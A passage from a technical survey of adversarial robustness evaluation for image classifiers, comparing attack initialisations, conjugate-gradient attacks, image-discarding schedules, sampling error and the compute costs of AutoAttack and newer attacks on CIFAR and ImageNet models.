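They then compared the methods at equal compute, giving each 20 restarts of 20 iterations on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. PGD from uniform starts left 46.06% of the images correctly classified. ODI, which spent two iterations of each run on initialisation and 18 on the attack, left 44.45%, slightly less than the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reached with 450 times as many iterations. After tuning, ODI reached 44.00% with 3,000 iterations per image, whereas MultiTargeted took 180,000 to reach 44.05%. The gain on the MNIST network was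 only 0.1 percentage points.

ODI helps a single run less reliably. Its first restart sometimes did worse than a uniform start, because a random direction can lead to a poor local maximum. The method needs several restarts to find at least one useful direction.

Tashiro and colleagues also tested six published defences. Going from one uniform start to 20 lowered the accuracy estimates by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and switching to ODI lowered them by a further 0.8 to 17 points. For the defence with the largest drop, the estimates were 59.69% with one uniform start, 56.49% with 20, and 39.52% with ODI. The ranking of the defences also changed.

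### Adaptive Direction Initialization

ODI draws its directions from the same distribution for every model. To see which directions had led to success, Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended CIFAR-10 models. For each adversarial example, they recorded the components of w for the true class and for the class the model wrongly chose. Both components would average about zero if the direction made no difference, but they found a bias on all 11 models, and it differed from model to model.

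The *Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* gives averages for 12 models. On eight, the successful directions mostly raised the wrong class's score and lowered the true class's, as one would expect. On three others, Feature Scatter, Interpolation and MMA, they raised both. When an image from the Interpolation model ended up in its highest-scoring wrong class, the average component was 0.34 for that class and 0.22 for the true class. On Regularization, the defence whose robustness estimate fell from 77.68% to 0.89%, successful directions lowered the wrong class and raised the true one, the opposite of the attack's goal. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these odd cases. If the gradients near the original image don't lead to a misclassification, starting in the "wrong" direction may move the attack to a point where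 the gradients are more useful.

Adaptive Direction Initialization (ADI) uses this bias in two steps. In the first restart it draws directions as ODI does and saves the vector w for every image that the attack breaks. It then adds up the saved vectors and keeps only the sign of each total:

$$\kappa_c = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\right)$$

where W is the set of saved vectors. In later restarts, it draws the components of each new direction from these ranges:

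| Component | If κ is negative | If κ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True class | uniform from −0.5 to 0.1 | uniform from −0.1 to 0.5 |
| One wrong class, chosen at random | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every other class | uniform from −1 to 1 | uniform from −1 to 1 |

The formula for κ is ambiguous. The index c could stand for a fixed class, such as "dog", or for a role, such as "the true class of this image". An invented example with four classes shows the difference. Suppose the first restart breaks three images with these directions:

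| Broken image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, misclassified as dog | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Dog, misclassified as cat | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ship, misclassified as truck | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.8 |

The next image is a dog that the attack has not yet broken. If ADI pools by class, the total for "dog" is positive, so it draws the dog component from between −0.1 and 0.5, say 0.3. Suppose it picks "truck" as the random wrong class. That total is also positive, so the truck component is 0.8. The cat and ship components are unrestricted draws, say −0.5 and 0.6. The direction, in the order cat, dog, ship, truck, is then (−0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8), and the first iterations increase −0.5 × cat score + 0.3 × dog score + 0.6 × ship score + 0.8 × truck score.

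If ADI pools by role, the true-class components are −0.6, −0.4 and −0.7, which sum to −1.7. The components for the wrongly chosen classes sum to 2.0. ADI now draws the dog component from between −0.5 and 0.1 and might get −0.3, while truck still gets 0.8. The direction becomes (−0.5, −0.3, 0.6, 0.8), which pushes the dog score down instead of up.

Liu and colleagues arrange their statistics by role, which suggests the second reading. In a test set with ten equally common classes, each class is the true one for only a tenth of the images, so pooling by class would largely blur the pattern the method is meant to exploit. But this is indirect evidence, and the formula fits either reading.

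### Where a better start helps

To test the directions on their own, Liu and colleagues compared random directions (ODI), adaptive directions (ADI), and adaptive directions with every sign reversed. Each version ran for 150 iterations per image, split into five restarts of 30. The figures are estimated robust accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model | Random | Adaptive | Reversed |
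|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 59.91 | 59.73 | 60.00 |
| RST | 59.80 | 59.63 | 59.81 |
| Proxy | 59.40 | 59.22 | 59.65 |
| HYDRA | 57.36 | 57.26 | 57.47 |
| MART | 56.58 | 56.48 | 56.86 |
| Pre-training | 55.11 | 54.96 | 55.48 |
| Self-adaptive | 53.48 | 53.33 | 53.59 |
| Interpolation | 42.52 | 40.01 | 55.47 |
| Feature Scatter | 38.68 | 38.29 | 40.90 |
| Sensible | 37.95 | 37.19 | 41.14 |
| Regularization | 9.99 | 7.75 | 24.82 |

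The starting direction has little effect on the robustness estimate for the first seven models. Adaptive directions lower the estimate by 0.10 to 0.18 points, and reversed directions raise it by at most 0.37. The effect is larger for the last four models, where adaptive directions lower the estimate by 0.39 to 2.51 points and reversed directions raise it by 2.22 to 14.83.

Ordinary PGD is also least accurate on the same four models. With 100 iterations per image, its estimates for them were 18 to 52 points higher than those of the full Adaptive Auto Attack, which combines ADI with a rule for dropping hard images. For the other seven models, the gap was less than two points. A better start therefore helps most where the gradients around the original image are misleading. On a model with informative gradients, most starts lead to the same result, as Mądry and colleagues observed.

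The gains on the first seven models are small, and some could be chance. In Tashiro and colleagues' tests, five repeats of ODI on one network differed by about 0.1 points, so a gain of that size on a single model is weak evidence. But ADI beat ODI on all 11 models, which would happen only about once in 2,000 tries if it were no better than ODI.

Most of the benefit comes from diversifying the outputs, and learning the directions adds a little more. Liu and colleagues gave several attacks 500 iterations per image on Feature Scatter. PGD with uniform starts left 52.98% of the images correctly classified, and a version of MultiTargeted with three target classes left 50.92%. ODI lowered the figure to 38.56%, and adding ADI lowered it to 37.92%. On OAAT, a model with no sign of masking, the best and worst of these four methods differed by half a percentage point.

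### Learning from the test images

ADI learns from the same test images on which it reports its results. Its estimate is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for that test set, because an adversarial example counts however the attacker found it, even by studying other test images. Tuning a classifier on its test set is a problem because the test score is supposed to predict how the classifier will do on new images, and tuning makes that prediction too optimistic. An attack estimate isn't used to make this prediction. A badly learned direction can only make the attack miss adversarial examples, which loosens the bound.

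Comparisons between methods are less reliable. ADI's result for one image depends on which other images are in the test set, since the first restart usually yields many more successes to learn from on 10,000 images than on 100. The same attack may therefore be weaker on a small sample, and a defence tested on that sample may look better than one tested on the full set.

Tuning also takes compute that researchers often leave out of the comparison. Gowal and colleagues chose the best PGD settings by a grid search and counted only the iterations of the best version, while MultiTargeted used one fixed schedule. This omission favoured PGD, so it doesn't undermine MultiTargeted's lead on CIFAR-10. When researchers tune a new attack on the models in their results table and compare it with an untuned baseline, the comparison favours the new attack. A fair comparison fixes the settings beforehand,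 uses the same images for every method, and counts the iterations used for learning.

### Conjugate-gradient attacks

A run can also become more diverse after it has started. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, introduced the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which keeps Auto-PGD's rule for the step size but changes the direction of each step. Writing g for the gradient of the loss, the new direction s is

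$$s^{k} = g^{k} + \beta^{k} s^{k-1}, \qquad \beta^{k} = \frac{\langle -g^{k},\, y^{k}\rangle}{\langle s^{k-1},\, y^{k}\rangle}, \qquad y^{k} = g^{k-1} - g^{k}$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. The attack then moves each pixel by the step size according to the sign of s. Auto-PGD always carries over the same fraction of its previous move, but in ACG the fraction β depends on how the gradient has just changed, and it can be large or negative. For a simple bowl-shaped function with n variables, the conjugate gradient method provably finds the optimum within n steps. That guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, so the case for ACG rests on experiments.

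Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG on 64 models from RobustBench. With five runs of 100 iterations each, ACG broke more images than Auto-PGD on all but one model. A single ACG run did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs on about three-quarters of the models, and an iteration takes about the same time in both attacks. The single run starts from the centre of the allowed set, so it needs no random draw.

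The largest gain was on MMA, where the share of misclassified images rose from 49.67% to 55.77%. On every other model the gain was at most 1.18 points. MMA is also one of the four models on which successful ODI directions raised the true class, so diversity again helps most where the usual direction of attack is a poor guide.

ACG seems to work partly by changing its target class during the search. For 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images, the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once during ACG's search, compared with only 1.36% for Auto-PGD. For 96.14% of the images that only ACG broke, the two attacks ended up targeting different classes. In effect, ACG does some of the switching between target classes in one run that MultiTargeted does across several.

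Yamamura and colleagues also switched between conjugate directions and plain gradients partway through an attack on MMA. Starting with conjugate directions broke between 55.77% and 55.84% of the images, as many as ACG, which uses conjugate directions throughout. The reverse order broke at most 50.85%. The diversity is useful early, while the steps are large, so the first part of an ACG run is much like a search for a good starting point.

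Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that β sometimes reached about 500. The old direction then outweighs the new gradient, and the attack repeats its previous step. Their version, ReACG, shrinks β when this happens and keeps the steps large for longer. They tuned the step schedule on five small CIFAR-10 networks and tested the attack on 30 other models, with 100 iterations and no restarts. With the margin loss, ReACG gave the lowest estimate on 25 of them, including all ten ImageNet models, where there are many more wrong classes to switch between. Its estimates were typically 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than ACG's.

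Random restarts further lowered the robustness estimates from both attacks, so restarts are still useful even when a single run is diverse. Which attack is better also depends on the compute budget. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG gave lower estimates in runs of up to about 200 iterations, but plain ACG did from 400 iterations on.

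## Dividing iterations among inputs

With a fixed compute budget, giving one image more iterations leaves fewer for the others. The attack estimate falls only when an unbroken image breaks, so the next iteration should go to the unbroken image it is most likely to break. Most evaluations instead give every image the same number of iterations, which Liu and colleagues call the naive strategy. Much of the effort then goes to images that have already broken or will never break.

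### Stopping on success

The easiest way to save iterations is to stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Many evaluations don't do this. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) reports that the standard PGD programs in three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) never check for success during a run, so every image gets the full number of iterations. Most successes come early, often within ten iterations. On an undefended ResNet-50, with a radius of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, the median ImageNet image took three iterations, so a 100-iteration run without the check would waste 97 on that image.

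Graphics processors handle images in batches, so finishing an image early saves computation only if the program removes it from the batch. *PGD-Imp* (2024) describes an attack designed to keep perturbations as faint as possible. The attack removes each image from the batch once it succeeds on that image, and continues with the rest.

Liu and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* reports pass counts for attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 that classified 3,837 of 5,000 ImageNet images correctly. AutoAttack broke all 3,837 with 0.39 million backward passes, or about 100 per image, which is the full length of its first run. Their own method, A3, stops on success and broke all of them with between one and two backward passes per image.

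On a well-defended model, most of the compute goes to images on which the attack never succeeds, and stopping after a success saves nothing on those images. To save more, the evaluator has to stop attacking some images before the attack has succeeded.

### Stopping a run that repeats itself

Sometimes an evaluator can stop a run early without missing an adversarial example. In PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum, each step depends only on the current point. If a run returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever. None of the points in that loop was misclassified, so the run cannot succeed.

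Suppose two pixels start at 100, and the attack has a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. The first pixel's gradient always points up, so the pixel rises to its limit of 108 and stays there. The second pixel's gradient changes sign at every step, so the pixel alternates between 102 and 104. Both pixels then return to the same values every two iterations, and the attack is in a loop. Doldo and colleagues found that this often happens on robust images. The attack keeps stepping towards an adversarial example outside the allowed set, and the projection keeps moving it back.

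Their program stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of every perturbation it has tried and stops when one recurs. It gives exactly the same robustness estimate as full-length PGD with up to 96% less computation. The reduction was largest on ImageNet, where several models needed about a tenth of the usual iterations. If no perturbation recurs, the program runs the usual number of iterations.

A loop shows only that one run has failed, and a restart from another point may still break the image. The argument also requires each move to depend only on the current point, so it does not apply to Auto-PGD, which uses momentum and shrinking steps, or to A3, which changes its step size during each run. Doldo and colleagues reply that fixed-step PGD is usually within one percentage point of AutoAttack's estimate on ImageNet, so an evaluator can run it first and use slower attacks only on the images it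 fails to break.

An evaluator can also reduce the compute each iteration uses. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, found that a network's activations barely change between iterations once an attack has nearly converged, especially in robust models. Their attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a threshold, and otherwise reuses the earlier result. With the same total compute, it was stronger than ordinary attacks run for fewer iterations. Because the reused values are approximate, the evaluator should confirm each success with a full forward pass. Otherwise, the estimate may no longer be an upper bound on robust accuracy.

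### Online Statistics-based Discarding

Liu and colleagues also drop images that are unlikely to break. Before each restart, their method, Online Statistics-based Discarding, sorts the images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values. An unbroken image has a negative margin loss, and the closer the loss is to zero, the closer the image is to breaking. If five images have losses of −0.2, −0.5, −1.1, −3.0 and −6.0, dropping 40% of them removes the last two.

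The share dropped before restart r, and the number of iterations that each remaining image then receives, are

$$\varsigma^{r} = \phi + r\,\iota, \qquad N^{r} = \gamma + r\,\nu$$

where r starts at 0. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues discard nothing at first (φ = 0) and increase the share by ι = 0.1 at each restart. The number of iterations starts at γ = 25 and rises by ν = 5 until it reaches 50. For images that never break, the first ten restarts work out as follows. The last column averages over all the images that were unbroken at the start, including those since discarded.

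| Restart | Iterations per remaining image | Share discarded | Average iterations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| 2 | 35 | 20% | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| 4 | 45 | 40% | 27 |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 6 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 7 | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| 8 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 9 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| **Total** | **425** | | **210** |

Without discarding, the same ten restarts would take 425 iterations per image, so discarding cuts the compute by about half, to an average of 210. The schedule divides these iterations unequally, giving 425 to the tenth of the images that look most promising and only 25 to the tenth that look least promising. These figures exclude the seven iterations that A3 uses to choose a starting point at each restart, which add 38.5 to the average with discarding and 70 without. After restart 9, the share of images discarded rises to 93.5%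 and then to 97%, so further restarts add few iterations.

The method works only if loss predicts which images will break. Liu and colleagues tested this on five CIFAR-10 models. They attacked every image with ODI for 2,000 iterations and labelled those that broke as "easy" and the rest as "hard". Then they repeated the attack and recorded where the easy images ranked by loss. The easy images ranked in the top 60% after 100 iterations, later in the top 5%, and eventually in the top 0.1%.

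The discarded share starts at zero and rises because the loss is a poor guide early in the attack, when only the bottom 40% look safe to drop. The schedule is slightly more conservative and doesn't drop 40% until each image has had 130 iterations.

Liu and colleagues measured the gain from discarding by adding it to four attacks, each with a compute budget of 500 iterations per image. All four already used Adaptive Direction Initialization to choose their starting points. I-FGSM is the attack by Kurakin and colleagues that preceded PGD. Each cell gives the estimated robust accuracy in percent, first without discarding and then with it.

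| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 59.66 → 59.50 | 53.36 → 53.24 | 51.09 → 51.01 | 38.24 → 36.70 |
| PGD | 59.61 → 59.51 | 53.37 → 53.23 | 51.08 → 51.04 | 38.08 → 36.72 |
| MultiTargeted | 60.11 → 59.71 | 53.69 → 53.34 | 51.50 → 51.18 | 38.41 → 36.74 |
| ODI | 59.65 → 59.51 | 53.34 → 53.26 | 51.09 → 51.00 | 37.92 → 36.75 |

Discarding lowered the estimate in all 16 cases. The estimate fell by 0.04 to 0.40 points on the first three models and by 1.17 to 1.67 on Feature Scatter, one of the models with signs of gradient masking. On that model, the attack seems to keep succeeding on new images after many restarts, so the extra iterations are useful.

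### Adaptive Auto Attack on nearly 50 models

Liu and colleagues ran the full A3, with both discarding and adaptive starting points, on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models, using the same settings for all of them. Its estimate was lower than AutoAttack's on every model, by an average of 0.1 percentage points, or about ten images in a test set of 10,000. The gap exceeded 0.16 points on only six models, and the largest was 0.46. A3 won a 2021 competition for white-box attacks on defended models, in which 1,681 teams took part.

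The main advantage is reduced compute. On average, A3 used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. On the large ULAT network, for example, forward passes fell from 51.2 million to 4.5 million and backward passes from 12.9 million to 2.2 million. The forward ratio is higher mainly because A3 leaves out Square, which accounts for most of AutoAttack's forward passes. The backward ratio is therefore the better measure of the reduction in gradient-based search. Neither ratio isolates the effect of discarding, since the two programs also differ in their losses, starting points and step sizes.

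On seven defended ImageNet models, the saving was about half as large, with AutoAttack using 4.5 to 5.7 times as many forward passes as A3 and 2.4 to 2.9 times as many backward passes. A3's estimates were at most 0.14 points below AutoAttack's, and on one model the two were equal. A3 used about 335 backward passes per surviving image on most CIFAR-10 models but 690 to 890 on the ImageNet models. AutoAttack's number per surviving image hardly changed, so the saving shrank because A3 did more work, which Liu and colleagues don't explain.

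A3 also reduces forward passes less on four weak CIFAR-10 defences, by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. The model CNL is a useful comparison because its A3 estimate of 39.83% is close to the estimates for three of the four. Forward passes are given in millions.

| Model | AutoAttack forward | A3 forward | AutoAttack backward | A3 backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNL | 32.70 | 2.74 | 8.70 | 1.34 |
| Feature Scatter | 30.00 | 11.02 | 8.20 | 5.44 |
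| Interpolation | 30.00 | 11.21 | 8.50 | 5.52 |
| Sensible | 28.20 | 10.66 | 7.80 | 5.25 |
| Regularization | 3.10 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 1.09 |

AutoAttack already takes little compute on Regularization, because its early attacks break almost every image and leave few for the later, more compute-intensive ones. A3 can therefore save little compute there.

On Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible, AutoAttack uses about as much compute as on CNL, but A3 uses four times as much. The published schedule doesn't explain this. It comes to about 254 iterations per image, including initialisation, or 2.3 million for Feature Scatter even if no image ever broke. A3 used 5.4 million, so it must have run many more restarts, or longer ones, than the schedule lists. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that misleading gradients make images break late and a few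 at a time, so the program has to run longer.

### Images discarded by mistake

In their test, Liu and colleagues labeled an image "hard" if ODI had not broken it after 2,000 iterations. A longer or different attack might still find adversarial examples for some of these images. Doldo and colleagues mention images that take PGD thousands of iterations to break. The test is also partly circular, since ODI supplied both the labels and the losses. It shows that loss predicts which images ODI will break, which isn't quite the same as predicting which images can be broken.

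Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested a related idea with a different attack. They compared the gap between the two highest logits on the original image with the distance to the nearest adversarial example that FAB could find. They ranked the images by each measure and calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On 30 of 32 defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A τ of 0.75 means the two measures put about seven of every eight pairs of images in the same order.

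On the other two models, τ was 0.43 and, for MMA, 0.28. MMA has other signs of gradient masking. A rule based on the logit gap that keeps 95% of the breakable images could discard only 17% of the robust ones on MMA, compared with 67% to 88% on the 30 ordinary models. Discarding half the images is therefore reasonable on most models but risky on MMA.

Online Statistics-based Discarding uses the loss during the attack, which should be a better guide than the gap on the original image because the attack has already explored part of the allowed set. On MMA, A3's estimate was still 0.24 points lower than AutoAttack's, so discarding cannot have hurt the estimate much relative to that benchmark. A model designed to give its most fragile images a very low margin loss could cause a larger error, because the method would drop those images first and never return to them.

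Discarding an image that the attack could have broken can only raise the estimate of robust accuracy, so the estimate is still a valid upper bound. The evaluator counts every discarded image as robust, so discarding 50 breakable images from a test set of 10,000 makes the estimate 0.5 percentage points higher than if the attack had broken them.

An evaluator can check how many breakable images were discarded by attacking a random sample of the discarded images for much longer. If the longer attack breaks none of 300 sampled images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would break at most about 1% of all the discarded images. With 6,000 images discarded from a test set of 10,000, that is up to 60 images, or 0.6 points of robust accuracy. If the longer attack breaks several of the sampled images, the loss is a poor guide to which images to discard on that model, and giving every image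 the same number of iterations is safer.

### Choosing the next image by its chance of breaking

Liu and colleagues fix their schedule in advance, so it drops the same share of images at each restart on every model. A more flexible method would estimate each image's chance of breaking and update it after every failed attack. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing which slot machine to play next.

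Suppose an image is breakable with probability q, and each restart breaks a breakable image with probability p. After k failed restarts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$p \cdot \frac{q(1-p)^k}{q(1-p)^k + 1 - q}$$

Let p be 0.3, and compare an image with a promising loss (q = 0.8) with an unpromising one (q = 0.2). The first restart has a 24% chance of succeeding on the promising image and a 6% chance on the other. After five failures on the promising image, its chance has fallen to 12%, which is still twice that of the untried image. It drops below 6% only after eight failures, and then the unpromising image should get the next restart.

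If every restart takes the same amount of compute and this model is right, always choosing the image with the highest current chance of success breaks the most images on average. Equal division gives the promising image too few restarts. Permanently discarding the unpromising image gives the promising one too many, because the attack never returns to the discarded image, however many restarts fail on the other.

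Estimating p and q is difficult. The evaluator would have to learn them from the model under test, and under gradient masking the loss may be a poor guide to q. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a simpler form of the idea, using the logit gap to choose which images get a thorough attack or an attempt at a proof. On MMA they trained a small network to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57. But the training required distances for 5,000 other images, and measuring each distance takes an attack, so the network would save little compute in a single evaluation.

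Liu and colleagues' schedule also resembles successive halving, a racing method for tuning machine-learning systems. It tries many settings briefly, drops the worst half and gives the rest more time. But tuning requires only one good setting, so losing the second-best does no harm. An evaluator wants to find every breakable image, and each one wrongly dropped makes the robustness estimate less accurate.

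### Testing fewer images

The most extreme way to divide iterations is to give some images none, which researchers often do by attacking only a random sample of the test set. They assume the sample is typical, because counting the untested images as robust would make the upper bound too high to be useful. Under this assumption, the estimate can be either above or below the true robust accuracy.

If the share of surviving images is s and the sample contains n images, the standard error is

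$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, this gives:

| Images attacked | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 128 | 4.3 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |

The sample figure falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. An estimate of 60% from 1,000 images is therefore compatible with a true figure of about 57% to 63%, even before allowing for adversarial examples that the attack missed. The table shows how well a sample predicts performance on new images of the same kind. A sample of 2,500 predicts the result on the full 10,000-image test set a little more accurately, with a standard error of 0.85 points, because it already contains a quarter of those images.

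Small samples are common when a defence is slow to run. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) uses 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed ones, which take several hours on a powerful graphics processor. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tests a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. One attack iteration takes 50 to 150 evaluations of a network, so the experiments use a fixed sample of 512 images. For most of the older defences tested for comparison, robust accuracy on the sample was within 1.5 points of the full RobustBench result, though one ImageNet model scored 31.06% on the sample and 29.22% on the full set. These gaps are about what chance alone would produce with 512 images.

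Ngnawé and colleagues estimate robustness on a whole test set from a small sample. They attack a few hundred random images, find the logit gap that best separates the robust ones from the rest, and then count how many images in the whole test set are classified correctly with a larger gap. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 points on most models. Using the accuracy on 300 random attacked images as the estimate would give an average error of about 2.3 points at 60% accuracy, so the improvement may be modest. The method was inaccurate on the two models where the logit gap predicted robustness poorly. It also counts some images as broken without finding an adversarial example for them, so it loses the guarantee that discarding keeps.

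Comparing two models takes fewer images if both are attacked on the same ones. Suppose model P resists the attack on 600 of 1,000 images and model Q on 580. If the models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the two-point difference would be 2.2 percentage points, too large for the difference to mean much. When the images are shared, most have the same outcome for both models and cancel out of the difference. If only P resists the attack on 40 images and only Q on 20, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and the two-point lead is fairly good evidence that P does better under this attack.

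An evaluator could also attack images in random order and stop as soon as one model is clearly ahead. This requires a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. If the evaluator instead runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every few images and stops at the first significant result, they will declare a difference between two equally robust models far more often than 5% of the time.

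*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attacks a quarter of the CIFAR test images, for 40 steps instead of 100. Its scores are half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which it attributes to borderline images that withstand the shorter attack. But with 2,500 images, sampling error alone could move a score by that much. In one case, the paper reports 38.6% for a CIFAR-100 network that Ngnawé and colleagues list at 39.18%. If the two are the same network, as the matching architecture suggests, the weaker attack produced the lower score, which can only have happened because the sample was slightly harder than the full test set.

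The paper argues that the inflation doesn't affect its comparisons, because every model gets the same images and the same attack. Using the same images does remove much of the sampling error, but the same attack can still inflate the models' scores by different amounts, because 40 steps may be enough for one model and too few for another. The paper compares ordinary networks with versions that have a new final layer, and it acknowledges that this layer disrupts gradients. Its smallest reported gain on CIFAR-100 is 0.4 points, or ten images out of 2,500, and a longer attack on the new version could plausibly succeed on ten more.

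## Dividing compute among attacks

An evaluator also has to decide which attacks to run. AutoAttack runs four because each can fail badly on some models. But on most models the four break nearly the same images, so the later ones lower the robustness estimate very little for the compute they use. A single strong attack may then give a tighter upper bound on robustness for the same number of passes.

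### The cost of each part of AutoAttack

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests AutoAttack and each of its four component attacks on a defended CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues. The pass counts are averages per test image.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 5,344 | 1,322 | 67.73% |
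| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 378 | 378 | 70.36% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 649 | 642 | 67.78% |
| FAB | 1,299 | 639 | 68.26% |
| Square | 3,873 | 0 | 74.05% |

Auto-PGD with the DLR loss came within 0.05 percentage points of the full ensemble, or five images in 10,000, using about a fifth as many passes. On a second network, the gap was 0.04 points.

AutoAttack's four member attacks use a total of 6,199 forward and 1,659 backward passes when run separately. This is more than AutoAttack itself uses, partly because it runs each later attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The cross-entropy attack also seems to have used about five restarts when run alone, since a single run of 100 iterations takes only about 100 backward passes per image.

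Square accounts for almost two-thirds of AutoAttack's forward passes. It runs on the roughly 68% of test images that are still unbroken and makes 5,000 queries on nearly all of them, which averages about 3,400 forward passes per image over the whole test set. Any new attack that omits Square therefore looks much faster when measured in forward passes, even if its gradient search is no more efficient.

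For example, the attack that Pan and colleagues propose takes 104 forward and 62 backward passes on this network. AutoAttack takes 51 times as many forward passes and 21 times as many backward passes. If AutoAttack left out Square, as the new attack does, it would need about 1,950 forward passes, which is still 19 times as many. The DLR attack alone takes 6 times as many forward passes and 10 times as many backward passes as the new attack.

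Square is included to detect gradient masking, and it adds almost nothing on a model with informative gradients. Running it on a random sample of the surviving images uses less compute and would still expose a large failure of the gradient-based attacks. A sample of 300 images takes at most 1.5 million forward passes, compared with about 34 million for the full test set.

Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes about 115 hours on one V100 GPU to evaluate the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, and 177 hours to evaluate the second-ranked model.

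### The Probability Margin Attack

AutoAttack's targeted attacks target nine wrong classes in turn. The minimum-margin attack, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, saves compute by targeting only a few highly ranked wrong classes. It keeps the perturbation that leaves the true class with the smallest lead.

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) changes the loss instead. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, measure the margin in probabilities rather than logits:

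$$L = p_{\max} - p_y, \qquad \nabla_x L = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\max}$$

Here p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The first term is the gradient of cross-entropy, which lowers the true class and raises all the wrong ones. The second is the gradient of an attack aimed at the most likely wrong class. The ordinary margin loss adds the same two gradients with equal weights, while PMA weights them by the current probabilities.

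Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the leading wrong class 0.3 and a third class 0.1. The gradient of PMA's loss combines the gradients of the three logits with weights of −0.42, 0.39 and 0.03. The ordinary margin loss uses weights of −1, 1 and 0. PMA's small positive weight on the third class lets that class rise too, so the attack can still switch targets. As the leading wrong class catches up with the true class, this weight shrinks to zero and the attack concentrates on one target.

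Using probabilities also means that PMA's gradient, like cross-entropy's, can vanish when the model is almost certain of the true class. Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 leading RobustBench models, which generally have usable gradients, so their results don't show how PMA would perform on a model that masks its gradients.

PMA optimizes one half of the loss for its first 25 iterations, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and the full loss for the other 75. In each stage the step size starts near 2ε and falls smoothly towards zero. Splitting the 100 iterations into several restarts made the attack weaker, because each restart cut short a search that was still making progress. On the network by Cui and colleagues, one run left 67.72% of the images correctly classified, two shorter runs left 67.80%, and five left 68.18%. Restarts help when there are iterations to spare.

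Replacing the loss in ordinary PGD lowered the estimates by 0.03 to 1.56 points compared with the best of three older losses. The reduction was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points. The complete attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models while taking about 3% as long. It matched or beat AutoAttack on three of the ten CIFAR-10 models.

Xie and colleagues also compared PMA with Adaptive Auto Attack at 100 iterations each. PMA's estimates were 0.5 to 1.4 points lower on five models. Adaptive Auto Attack's figures for two other models are identical, apparently by mistake. But Adaptive Auto Attack normally uses more than twice as many iterations, and its gains come from learning over many restarts. The comparison favors PMA for quick estimates, but the order could change with more compute.

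### Testing on a million images

Xie and colleagues assembled CC1M, a set of one million captioned pictures from the web, to show what a fast attack makes possible. They removed dead links, icons and statistical outliers. The pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers took the model's prediction on the clean picture as the correct answer and counted an attack as successful if it changed that prediction. They call the share of unchanged predictions "relative robustness".

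For the five top ImageNet models, measured robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the new pictures. Xie and colleagues conclude that small tests hide a large robustness gap. However, the number of pictures can't explain the drop, because the standard error on 10,000 pictures is only about 0.4 points. The kind of picture matters more. Many web pictures probably show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the model's original prediction is a guess that a small change can easily overturn. A picture altered to change an already wrong prediction is also not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

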